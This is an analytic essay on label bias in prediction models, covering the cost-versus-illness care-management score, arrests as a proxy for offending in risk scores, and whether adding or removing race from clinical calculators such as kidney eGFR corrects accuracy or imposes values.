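Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released synthetic ones with similar statistical patterns. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 48,784 of these records to audit the score again, this time within groups of patients with similar medical histories. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and trained two models that differed only in whether the label was cost or illness.

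The converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the true figure of 1.36, because two large errors cancelled out. It predicted 0.78 too few conditions for the third of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for healthier patients.

The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients, but 33% of white patients, belonged to the high-blood-pressure group, where the score was too low for both races. The rest arose between Black and white patients with similar histories. Within the high-blood-pressure group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'.

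Changing the label from cost to illness reduced the overall racial gap from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. The cost model had also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the change removed that gap. The remaining racial gap is small, though its margin of error only just excludes zero.

These results support the original finding but don't confirm it independently, since the synthetic records came from the same hospital's patients. The new label may also contain errors. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients in the original study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the new model would still underestimate their needs. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against recorded outcomes can't detect this problem. Researchers could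 detect it by testing a random sample of patients, then use the misclassification formula to calculate how much illness is missing from each group's records.

### Repair or replacement?

The switch from cost to illness was a correction that restored accuracy if the algorithm was always meant to predict need. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, its stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that a programme could manage them. On this reading, cost was a faulty proxy for need, and the new label brought the output closer to the target. The laboratory tests are strong evidence for this view because they measured illness separately from both cost and the number of diagnoses.

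The manufacturer could reply that hospitals also run these programmes to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. If the score was meant to predict future spending, the original was accurate for both races, and the illness label made it worse, capturing 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. Hospitals might still have good reasons to use the illness label, but they would be changing what the score is meant to predict.

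However, even a hospital that cares only about money has reason to doubt the cost label. Care management reduces costs mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants savings should therefore predict avoidable costs. The model that did so selected a group that was 21.0% Black, about one and a half times the share in the group selected by the model for total cost.

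A programme does the most good by choosing the patients who will benefit most from it. Both sides also assume, as hospitals do, that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but the study did not test this. An extra nurse may not be able to help some very sick people. A trial that enrolled patients at random could measure the benefit directly, and its results might support a label that nobody has tried.

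Given the stated goal, calling the switch a correction seems largely right. But "need" can be defined in more than one way. A simple count of conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure, and the manufacturer's combined label also requires someone to decide how much cost should count. An auditor should ask for a statement of purpose that the developer wrote before anyone knew which patients each label would favour.

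In their research on health-plan payment, Bergquist and colleagues instead change the spending data towards the level of spending they want to see, then fit the payment formula to the altered data. Governments that pay private insurers for each member often base the payment on what insurers have spent on similar people. If insurers have spent too little on some patients, a formula fitted to the original data will keep paying too little for them.

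Suppose insurers spend $8,000 a year on each patient with a certain illness, and officials believe that good care costs $10,000. Raising the recorded figure to $10,000 changes the target from actual to desired spending. It doesn't correct a mistake, because the insurers did spend $8,000. Medical evidence can help officials choose the new figure, and a formula can predict it well or badly, but accurate predictions of it would exceed the spending in the insurers' accounts by $2,000 per patient, by design.

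The care-management developers could have done something similar by keeping the cost label and adding $1,801 to every Black patient's recorded cost. Their model might then have ranked patients better by illness, but the label would no longer have accurately recorded cost or anything else.

### Arrests and offences

Courts in many American states use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial or release on parole. A crime does harm whether or not the police catch anyone, so a score meant to protect the public should predict offences. Developers train these scores on arrests instead because they have no record of all offences. Nobody can examine a sample of defendants to find out which have committed crimes, the way a doctor can test a sample of patients for diabetes.

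The misclassification formula still applies, but sensitivity is now the share of reoffenders whom the police arrest, and perfect specificity means that they arrest no one who has not reoffended. Suppose the police re-arrest 20% of group A and 30% of group B, with no false arrests. Very different reoffending rates could produce these figures, depending on the share of reoffenders arrested in each group.

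| Reoffenders arrested in A | Reoffenders arrested in B | True reoffending in A | True reoffending in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 37.5% |

If reoffenders in B are 1.5 times as likely to be caught as those in A, the true rates are equal, because 0.20 / *d* = 0.30 / (1.5 × *d*) for any detection rate *d* in A. We can't tell from the arrest records which row is correct. An adjustment that gives both groups the same average risk makes the score more accurate if the middle row is correct, but erases a real difference if the top row is correct.

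False arrests would change the estimate again. If the police catch 60% of reoffenders in B but also arrest 5% of the people there who have not reoffended, the true reoffending rate in B is about 45% instead of 50%.

### What is known about who gets caught

For drug crimes, a detection ratio of 1.5 or more between Black and white Americans is easy to believe. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. These surveys depend on honest answers, but dishonesty would have to be very common to explain such a difference.

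Violent crime shows a different pattern. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often police made an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
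|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For assault and robbery, the police were clearly more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one. Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders.

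The researchers offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute.

No single correction factor for race could fit all this evidence. A factor based on drug arrests would lower Black defendants' estimated risk, and one based on robbery would raise it. The team also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that controlled for the weapon, the location, the relationship between victim and offender and other details. The estimated effect changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which crimes they included.

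The errors depend on the type of crime as well as on race. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of the rapes in these data and in more than half of the aggravated assaults, so a score trained on arrests will tend to make sex offenders look safer than they are.

Some researchers consider arrests for violence a nearly unbiased measure of offending, because the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in national surveys. Fogliato and colleagues reply that a match on average can hide large differences between places and types of crime, for example if police in one city caught too few offenders and police in another caught many more. That seems right, but the surveys still make it less likely that police bias explains most of the recorded racial gap in violent crime.

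Police data can't supply the missing detection rates. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police, and the national data don't identify offenders from one incident to the next. That second gap matters because risk scores predict whether a person will be arrested at least once over a period. Someone who commits *n* offences, each with an independent chance *q* of arrest, is arrested at least once with probability

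1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q*, the chance of being caught for each crime, is 20% in one group and 30% in another, people who offend once are 1.5 times as likely to be caught in the second group. For people who offend five times, the chances of being caught at least once are 67% and 83%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. A developer who applied the single-crime ratio to people who offend repeatedly would overcorrect.

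### Testing a range of assumptions

When nobody can measure the errors, an auditor can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how large they would have to be to change a conclusion. In a 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial score that courts have used to predict reoffending, with data from Broward County, Florida.

The analysis assumes that there are no false arrests and that some white defendants reoffend without being caught. To keep the mathematics simple, it treats the arrest records of Black defendants as complete, though the authors show how to drop this assumption. If *h* is the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders, *r* the share whom the police re-arrest and *m* the share who are re-arrested after the score rated them low risk, then

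*m* / (*r* + *h*) ≤ true share of reoffenders missed ≤ (*m* + *h*) / (*r* + *h*)

The lower limit applies if all the hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores, and the upper limit applies if they all had low-risk scores.

In the Broward County data, COMPAS missed 48% of the white defendants who were re-arrested and wrongly flagged 23% of those who were not. Suppose 400 of 1,000 white defendants are re-arrested and another 120 reoffend without being caught.

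| Assumption | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reoffenders | 48% | 23% |
| 120 hidden, all rated high risk | 37% | 4% |
| 120 hidden, all rated low risk | 60% | 29% |

In the real data, a hidden share of 12 percentage points would also raise white defendants' reoffending to the rate recorded for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found that if the true rates were equal, most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders would widen the racial gaps in COMPAS's errors, which some people had dismissed as a side effect of different reoffending rates. No distribution would shrink both the gap in missed reoffenders and the gap in false alarms.

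Hidden reoffending can also make an accurate score look biased. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If such a tool predicts that 50% of white offenders will reoffend and the police re-arrest 45%, its prediction looks 5 points too high. But if one white reoffender in ten escapes arrest, the true rate is 50% and the prediction is correct. Lowering it to match the arrests would then introduce an error.

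*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes software that automates this kind of analysis, and the limits the software computes match those that Fogliato and colleagues derived algebraically. The paper also warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. In the example with re-arrest rates of 20% and 30%, the conclusion changes at a detection ratio of 1.5. An auditor can compare that ratio with outside evidence, and would probably find it plausible if most of the arrests were for drugs and implausible if most were for assault or robbery. If the records don't separate the offences, the verdict has to be "undetermined".

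### When leaving out a variable improves accuracy

Developers usually give a model all the data they have, on the theory that useless variables do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that when the label is a proxy, an extra variable can make predictions of the real target worse, even though it will generally improve predictions of the proxy.

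Suppose two people have three past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed area where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other lives where only a quarter do. We would estimate about 6 past offences for the first person and 12 for the second. If the average person with a record has committed 8, and people tend to move halfway back towards the average over time, we would expect 7 future offences from the first person and 10 from the second. But we would expect 3.5 future arrests for the first person and only 2.5 for the second.

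A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give a person in a heavily policed area a higher score than an otherwise identical person in a less policed one. The difference is accurate as a prediction of arrests but not of offences. Without that input, both people get the same score, which is closer to the truth about offending.

The general rule compares people who are alike on all the model's other variables. If a variable is positively correlated with the proxy among such people but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round, the developer should leave it out. In symbols, with *Y* as the true outcome, *Y*′ as the proxy, *Z* as the variable in question and *X* as the other variables, leave out *Z* if

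sign of Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = − sign of Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping *Z* then reduces the average squared error on the true outcome, or leaves it unchanged, provided the model's predictions are linear in *Z*. They also prove, in support of the usual practice, that extra information does no harm and generally helps if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to any of the variables.

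A developer can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data, but can't calculate the correlation with the true outcome without knowing that outcome. To see how much this matters, the team simulated future offending under different assumptions, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. A model using age and past arrests did better without the neighbourhood as an input if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, but did better with it if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Deleting the neighbourhood could therefore restore accuracy or reduce it, and a developer can't tell which from arrest data alone.

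The synthetic care-management records include both cost and illness, so they allow a proper test. The team trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available variables, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. Among the patients each model selected, the team counted those who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

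Leaving out those 22 variables therefore restored some accuracy, even though the model was still trained on cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers who can't measure the true outcome for everyone should measure it for a small group and use the results to decide which variables to keep. A hospital could do this with a few hundred medical examinations. For offending, which can't be measured directly even for a small group, they recommend simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and reporting how the choice of variables depends on those assumptions.

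## Adding or removing race in clinical prediction

Removing race from a medical calculator can make it more or less accurate, just as removing neighbourhood from a risk score can make it more or less accurate about offending. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Their reasons include both accuracy and other aims, so an auditor has to work out what a race term contributed before judging its removal.

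### How race can predict a disease it doesn't cause

Suppose one person in five has a parent or sibling with a certain disease. These people have a 6% risk of getting it themselves, and everyone else has a 2% risk. These figures are the same in groups A and B, which are equal in size, but doctors have recorded 90% of the family histories in A and only 40% of those in B. People with no recorded history are therefore more likely to have an affected relative in B than in A, and their average risk is 2.5% in B and 2.1% in A.

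A model without race has to give all of these people the same risk, about 2.3%, which is too high for A and too low for B. A race term corrects both averages. Race has no effect on the disease in this example, but it helps show how much to trust a blank in the records. In real data, a race term can also stand in for unrecorded causes, such as pollution or poor access to care.

Whether to use the race term depends on more than average accuracy. Like a race-based oximeter offset, the term can be right for the group but wrong for some of its members. If a doctor has questioned a patient in B carefully and ruled out a family history, the patient's true risk is 2%, and the race term moves the prediction further from it. The term may also make no practical difference. If doctors offer a scan only above 3%, they will treat people at 2.1% and 2.5% alike.

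### Family history and colorectal cancer

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) reports a similar pattern in data on colorectal cancer. The data come from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited people between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres in twelve south-eastern states. The sample was 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had the disease, 53,805 of them Black and 24,031 white. Within ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the white participants developed it, according to surveys, cancer registries and death records.

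Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% vs. 4.4%). After adjustment for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

The team fitted two logistic regressions. The first left out race and used the inputs of an existing government risk tool, including age, sex, weight, smoking, exercise and past bowel examinations. The second added two race terms:

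log-odds of cancer = *a* + *bF* + *cB* + *d*(*F* × *B*) + other inputs

Here *F* is 1 for someone who reports a family history, and *B* is 1 for a Black participant. The term with *d* lets family history matter more in one group than in the other.

In the first model, a reported family history raised everyone's odds by 26%. In the second, it raised white participants' odds by 80% and Black participants' by 2%. Black participants who reported no family history had 38% higher odds than similar white participants. Zink and colleagues think this difference probably has several causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

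They tested both models on the half of the data they had set aside. The table shows how well each model's scores separated people who developed cancer from people who didn't (0.5 is chance).

| Participants | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| White | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| All | 0.606 | 0.613 |

These gains are tiny, and the one for all participants falls just short of statistical significance. But this measure depends only on how a model ranks people, and adding the same amount to every Black participant's log-odds can't change how they rank relative to each other. Calibration shows the effect better, because the model without race predicted too little cancer for Black participants and too much for white ones, while the model with race was better calibrated for both groups.

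The race terms also changed who would be flagged for screening. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample and, judging by the ten-year rates, had about 72% of the cancers. In the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, they made up 66.1% under the first model and 74.4% under the second. The results were similar for the top 25%, 10% and 1%.

Adding race was therefore a correction that restored accuracy in predicting diagnosed cancer within ten years in this population. If doctors missed more cancers in Black participants, the true difference in risk would be larger. However, the study counted people whom a model would flag and did not follow anyone through screening. US guidance already recommends screening from age 45.

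It is less clear that missing family histories explain the result. If a true family history raises the odds by 80% in both groups and under-reporting is the only problem, the apparent effect would fall to even the top of its plausible range only if more than two in five of the Black participants who reported no history actually had one, which seems far too many. Chance or other mistakes, such as naming the wrong cancer, may have contributed. Zink and colleagues acknowledge several kinds of misreporting, and their main finding held when they coded the "don't know" answers differently and controlled for income, education and insurance.

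The cause matters to patients. By a rough calculation from the published odds, the race terms lower the predicted risk of Black participants who report a family history by about a tenth. If the reports are often wrong, the lower prediction is correct on average, but it underestimates the risk of someone whose mother's diagnosis is confirmed by hospital records. More accurate family histories would help that patient in a way a race term can't.

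### Kidney function

Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The result, known as eGFR, is in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The equation that became standard in 2009 used creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. For a patient with an estimate of 19, this gives

19 × 1.159 = 22

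In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their filtration falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. A white patient with an estimate of 19 qualified, while a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test had an estimate of 22 and did not. The Black patient's estimate before the race adjustment had to fall to about 17.3 for the adjusted one to reach 20.

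The multiplier dates back to studies in the 1990s that found higher creatinine in Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. Critics have since discredited that explanation, but this doesn't show that the multiplier made estimates less accurate, because its developers had fitted it to measured filtration.

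Kidney equations, unlike the lung equations, can be checked against a reference measurement that works in sick patients. Researchers inject a tracer and measure how quickly the kidneys clear it. Inker and colleagues, who developed a replacement equation in 2021, compared the equations' estimates with these measurements. The table shows the median errors.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
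|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier without refitting the equation nearly doubled the size of the median error for Black participants. Refitting kept their error about as large as it was originally, but in the opposite direction, and increased the error for everyone else. After refitting, the difference between the groups' median errors was 7.5, up from 3.2.

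The 2021 equation looks better on another common measure, the share of estimates within 30% of measured filtration. That share rose from about 85% to 87% for Black participants and fell from about 90% to 87% for other participants. Accuracy became more equal between the groups but did not improve overall.

A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the 2021 equation anyway. Delgado and colleagues, writing for the task force, explained that the equation left out race, drew on diverse data and was immediately available to every laboratory. They also judged that its performance was acceptable and that its likely consequences were not disproportionately bad for any one group. Acceptable performance is a minimum standard, so these reasons would not justify choosing the equation over other creatinine equations on accuracy alone. Judged against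 measured filtration, removing race was an adjustment that imposed values, though the task force limited it by requiring reasonable accuracy.

The task force also encouraged laboratories to measure cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than one using creatinine alone, with smaller differences between groups. AJMC's *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find* describes a later analysis in which the creatinine-only equation reduced or hid racial differences in kidney failure and death. One possible reason is that a Black patient's kidneys filter better than those of a white patient with the same race-free estimate, which could mask a higher risk from other causes.

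Whether an error helps or harms a patient depends on the decision being made. Deleting the race term from the old equation leads to more diagnoses of kidney disease among Black patients and makes more of them eligible for transplants. But an expert reviewer for *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that it can also lead doctors to underuse or underdose drugs for cancer, diabetes and pain in Black patients, and can keep these patients out of clinical trials. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called for doctors to use race-free estimates in decisions about drugs too.

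### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for allocating organs, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in its system in July 2022. People already on the waiting list kept the waiting-time start dates they had received under the old equations, so in January 2023 the network required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the race term had delayed and to apply for earlier dates for them.

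According to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), to qualify, a candidate must be registered as Black or African American and have a record of an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or lower without the race term. Since September 2025, hospitals have also needed a written procedure for confirming candidates' race and searching for old test results.

In FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, Dexter Welch, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, began accruing waiting time when he started dialysis in April 2018. In late 2023 the hospital found a September 2011 test that estimated his kidney function at 23 with the race term and 19 without it. The difference comes from an older equation with a larger multiplier, 1.21. The network gave him another 2,417 days of waiting time, worth 6.62 points at 1/365 of a point per day. By then he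 had been too ill to receive a kidney for over a year, so the extra points could not help him.

Whether the new dates are accurate depends on what they are meant to record. If they should record when a candidate's test results would have qualified without the race term, the hospital can recalculate the old results exactly. If they should record when the candidate's measured filtration fell to 20, the new date may be too early. Hospitals may use the "non-Black" estimate that laboratories used to report alongside the "Black" one. If that estimate came from the 2009 equation, it is the version that was furthest from measured filtration for Black participants in Inker and colleagues' data. The medians in that data also cover people with much healthier kidneys, so they can't show how large the error is near 20.

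The strongest argument for the rule is equal treatment. Two candidates of the same age and sex with the same creatinine should have the same place in the queue, and only Black candidates lost time to the multiplier. An opponent could correctly point out that the creatinine equations misjudge many individuals of every race, such as unusually muscular people, and that the rule gives time back only to members of one group. But those other errors did not come from an instruction to treat patients differently by race. Where old test results exist, the rule exactly reverses that instruction's effect on waiting time, but it is a much less certain correction of anyone's measured kidney function.

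BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* reports that 21,119 candidates had received new dates by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The figures come from a study, led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, that compared transplant rates before and after the 2023 rule among 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black listings.

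The study's data begin in January 2022, so it had only about a year of earlier transplant rates for comparison. The ban on race-based estimates took effect during that year, so the study's estimate may include some of the ban's effect. Rates for other candidates did not fall, which commentators took as evidence that nobody lost out. But Khazanchi cautioned in Oza (2026), *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that more kidneys had become available. Each kidney goes to one person, so moving some people up the queue moves others down, even when everyone's chances are improving. HCPLive reported that the gains for Black candidates had levelled off by May 2026.

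The rule also helps only people who have old test results. At one transplant centre, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 Black patients as eligible for a change, of whom 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the needed laboratory records, 26 had left the waiting list, 26 had already had a transplant and nine had died. Khazanchi noted that the policy favours people who had regular care and may worsen some other inequities. Hospitals complained about paperwork. Poff's (2025) briefing paper for the network's board records opposition to requiring hospitals to go back and notify everyone registered since January 2024.

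Black patients have sued the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that ran the waiting list, over the original race term, not the restored waiting time. Anthony Randall sued in California in 2023 and received a kidney while the case was pending. In *Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed his request for an injunction but let his discrimination claims against UNOS proceed. In February 2026, the judge was considering whether to make the case a class action, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

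In Welch's case, a Tennessee court rejected the federal discrimination claim against UNOS but allowed discrimination claims against the hospital to continue. *At Heart of Intentionality* (Offner, 2025) lists a third suit, in Washington. In September 2026, UNOS was still trying to get out of a proposed class action. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports UNOS's argument that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores.

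### Calculators that dropped race and calculators that kept it

A race term can raise or lower a Black patient's predicted risk, so removing it can lead to less care or more. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* reports that the term raised predicted risk in the older US heart-risk calculator and later became optional. The newer equations omit it, which may explain the fall in statin recommendations for Black adults.

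A widely used calculator estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original version gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women, which might have discouraged doctors from offering them the option. In 2021 its developers replaced it with a version that leaves out race and adds treatment for high blood pressure. The new version separated successes from failures about as well as the old one, but that doesn't show whether its predictions are still right on average for each group. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that hospitals around Philadelphia have made their calculator race-neutral.

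Other developers defended their race terms by pointing to differences in recorded outcomes. The US version of FRAX, which estimates the risk of broken bones, gave a Black woman 0.43 times the risk of a white woman with the same risk factors. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons included race in its estimates of the risk of dying after heart surgery, though it acknowledged that it didn't know why the risks differed. In one low-risk example, changing the patient's race from white to Black raised the estimated risk from 0.49% to 0.59%.

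Broken hips and deaths after surgery are hard to miss, so hospitals can check predictions of them more easily than predictions of diagnosed illness. An accurate race term may still be unsuitable for some uses. A surgeon may want it when advising a patient about the risk of an operation. But if regulators use the same term to calculate a hospital's expected deaths, they may excuse a hospital where worse care causes more deaths among Black patients.

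### The disagreement between Vyas and Manski

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones made the best-known case against race terms in 2020, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They reviewed calculators from across medicine and argued that many "may direct more attention or resources to white patients". They asked developers to check whether a race term rests on sound evidence, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether using it would reduce or worsen health inequities. These checks would not rule out every race term. For example, a term that corrects for poorly recorded family histories and flags more Black patients for screening might well pass.

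In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), the economist Charles Manski answers four common arguments for removing race from clinical prediction. Two are that race is a social category and that nobody has shown it causes the illness. Manski says neither bears on prediction, because a variable can be useful if it is statistically associated with the outcome, whatever the reason. The other two are that including race worsens inequities and offends people. Manski treats these as factual claims with little evidence behind them, and notes that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

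His argument for including race is that more information can't make the best available decisions worse on average. Suppose a drug does more good than harm for people whose risk is above 5%. Among otherwise similar patients, the risk is 4% in group A and 8% in group B, and the groups are equal in size. A model without race predicts a 6% risk for every patient, so they all take the drug. If the model includes race, doctors can avoid giving the drug to group A, where it would do more harm than good. If group A's risk were 5.5% instead, including race would change no decision and bring no benefit.

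This argument assumes that doctors know the true probability of each outcome for each kind of patient. Real models estimate these probabilities from limited data, often using proxy labels. In the care-management case, a race term would probably have lowered Black patients' scores, making the model better at predicting cost and worse at predicting illness.

Briggs (2022), whom Manski quotes, raises the related objection that "race is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal" because it stands in for many social and biological variables. Its association with an illness may therefore change from place to place and over time. The objection doesn't refute Manski, who limits his claim to prediction within a population, but it is a good reason to retest a race term wherever doctors want to use it.

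Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey, in which most people accepted race as an input, weakens the argument that using race causes offence, though the sample did not represent any country's patients. The waiting-time studies support Vyas and colleagues' concern about access to treatment. Manski is right that the social origin of racial categories doesn't make a prediction inaccurate. But he argues for using every informative variable in order to maximize the average benefit to patients, and people who give more weight to equality can reject that goal without being wrong about prediction.

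### Testing a deletion

To judge the effect of removing race from a model, an auditor should compare three versions on fresh data: the original, the original with its race term deleted, and one refitted without race. The last two need separate tests, as the kidney equations show. For each group, the auditor should report the average error, the spread of errors and the mistakes near the decision threshold, checking predictions against the most trusted measurement available.

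| Result of the deletion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Predictions move closer to the reference measurement in every group | It restored accuracy |
| Predictions move further from a proxy label but closer to the target | It restored accuracy, because the race term had learned the label's error |
| Predictions improve for one group and get worse for another | It redistributed error, and the developer should explain why that is acceptable |
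| Predictions get worse overall, and the developer wanted to avoid using race | It traded accuracy for another aim |
| No trustworthy measurement of the target exists | Undetermined |

Deleting a race term can restore accuracy if the developer estimated the term from too few people and it mostly reflects chance, or if the pattern it captured no longer holds in the population where the model is used. Showing that the original explanation for the term was wrong, as with muscle mass, is not enough to establish that deleting it restores accuracy. If accuracy falls after the deletion, that does not prove the developer wanted to impose a value, since they may have made a mistake. Records of why they made the change can help settle which it was.

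The auditor should also ask what happens when the developer adds a better measurement of what race stood in for, such as cystatin C or a complete family history. If race then no longer improves predictions in new data, the developer can remove it without losing accuracy. If it still improves them, the auditor can report how much less accurate the predictions would be for each group without it.

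## Causal adjustment: removing a distortion or removing an injustice

Comparing a risk calculator's predictions with what later happened to patients works if the calculator is meant to predict outcomes under ordinary care. But doctors deciding whether to start a drug want to know what would happen without it, which nobody can observe in patients who took it. Estimating that outcome requires assumptions about cause and effect. Fairness researchers use similar methods to estimate what a prediction would have been without discrimination or unequal schooling. The mathematics can look almost the same in both cases, so an auditor has to look at what is being estimated to tell whether an adjustment removes a distortion or an injustice.

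### Confounding, mediation and selection

Each arrow in this diagram means that one thing affects another.

```
         earlier illness
     ↙                    ↘
drug ──→ blood pressure ──→ heart attack
     ↘                    ↙
         enters the data
```

Earlier illness can make a helpful drug look harmful because it is a confounder, a common cause of taking the drug and having a heart attack. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model built on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model estimates an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within 5 years. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. The 11% may be a good forecast for women like her, but the difference is not a reason to stop the medication, because people who take it have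 often had high blood pressure for years, and the model doesn't include that history.

Blood pressure is a mediator, because the drug works through it. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same current blood pressure would hide the drug's benefit. In a study of 17 million British patients, smokers seemed less likely to die of covid-19 than similar non-smokers, probably because the model adjusted for lung diseases that smoking causes. Van Geloven and colleagues report that this result nearly led France to leave smokers out of its policies for protecting vulnerable people.

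The bottom of the diagram shows selection. If taking the drug and having a heart attack both affect who enters the data, the two can be associated in the data even if neither causes the other. Suppose a covid app attracts people who rarely exercise and people who feel ill. Active people who use it will often be ill, so exercise will look like a risk factor for infection.

Controlling for a variable can remove an error, hide a real effect or create a false one. The data alone usually can't show which has happened.

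### Risk without treatment

Heart-risk calculators are built from data on people who were untreated when doctors measured their risk, but many of those people start treatment later. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this "treatment drop-in". Treatment drop-in lowers the number of heart attacks in the data, most of all among people whose doctors thought they were at high risk.

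Suppose 1,000 people have the same inputs in a heart-risk calculator. Half have a family history of heart disease, which their doctors know about but the calculator doesn't use. Without statins, 16% of those with a family history and 8% of the others would have a heart attack within ten years, an average of 12%. Doctors give statins to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter.

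| Method | Calculation | Estimated risk without statins |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | (48 + 16 + 6 + 32) / 1,000 | 10.2% |
| Keep only untreated people | (16 + 32) / 500 | 9.6% |
| Weight the untreated people | (5 × 16 + 1.25 × 32) / 1,000 | 12% |

Dropping the treated people makes the estimate worse, because most of those who remain have no family history. The last method weights each untreated person by one divided by their chance of going untreated, so people with a family history get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and people without one get 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted untreated group then represents everyone, including the people who were treated.

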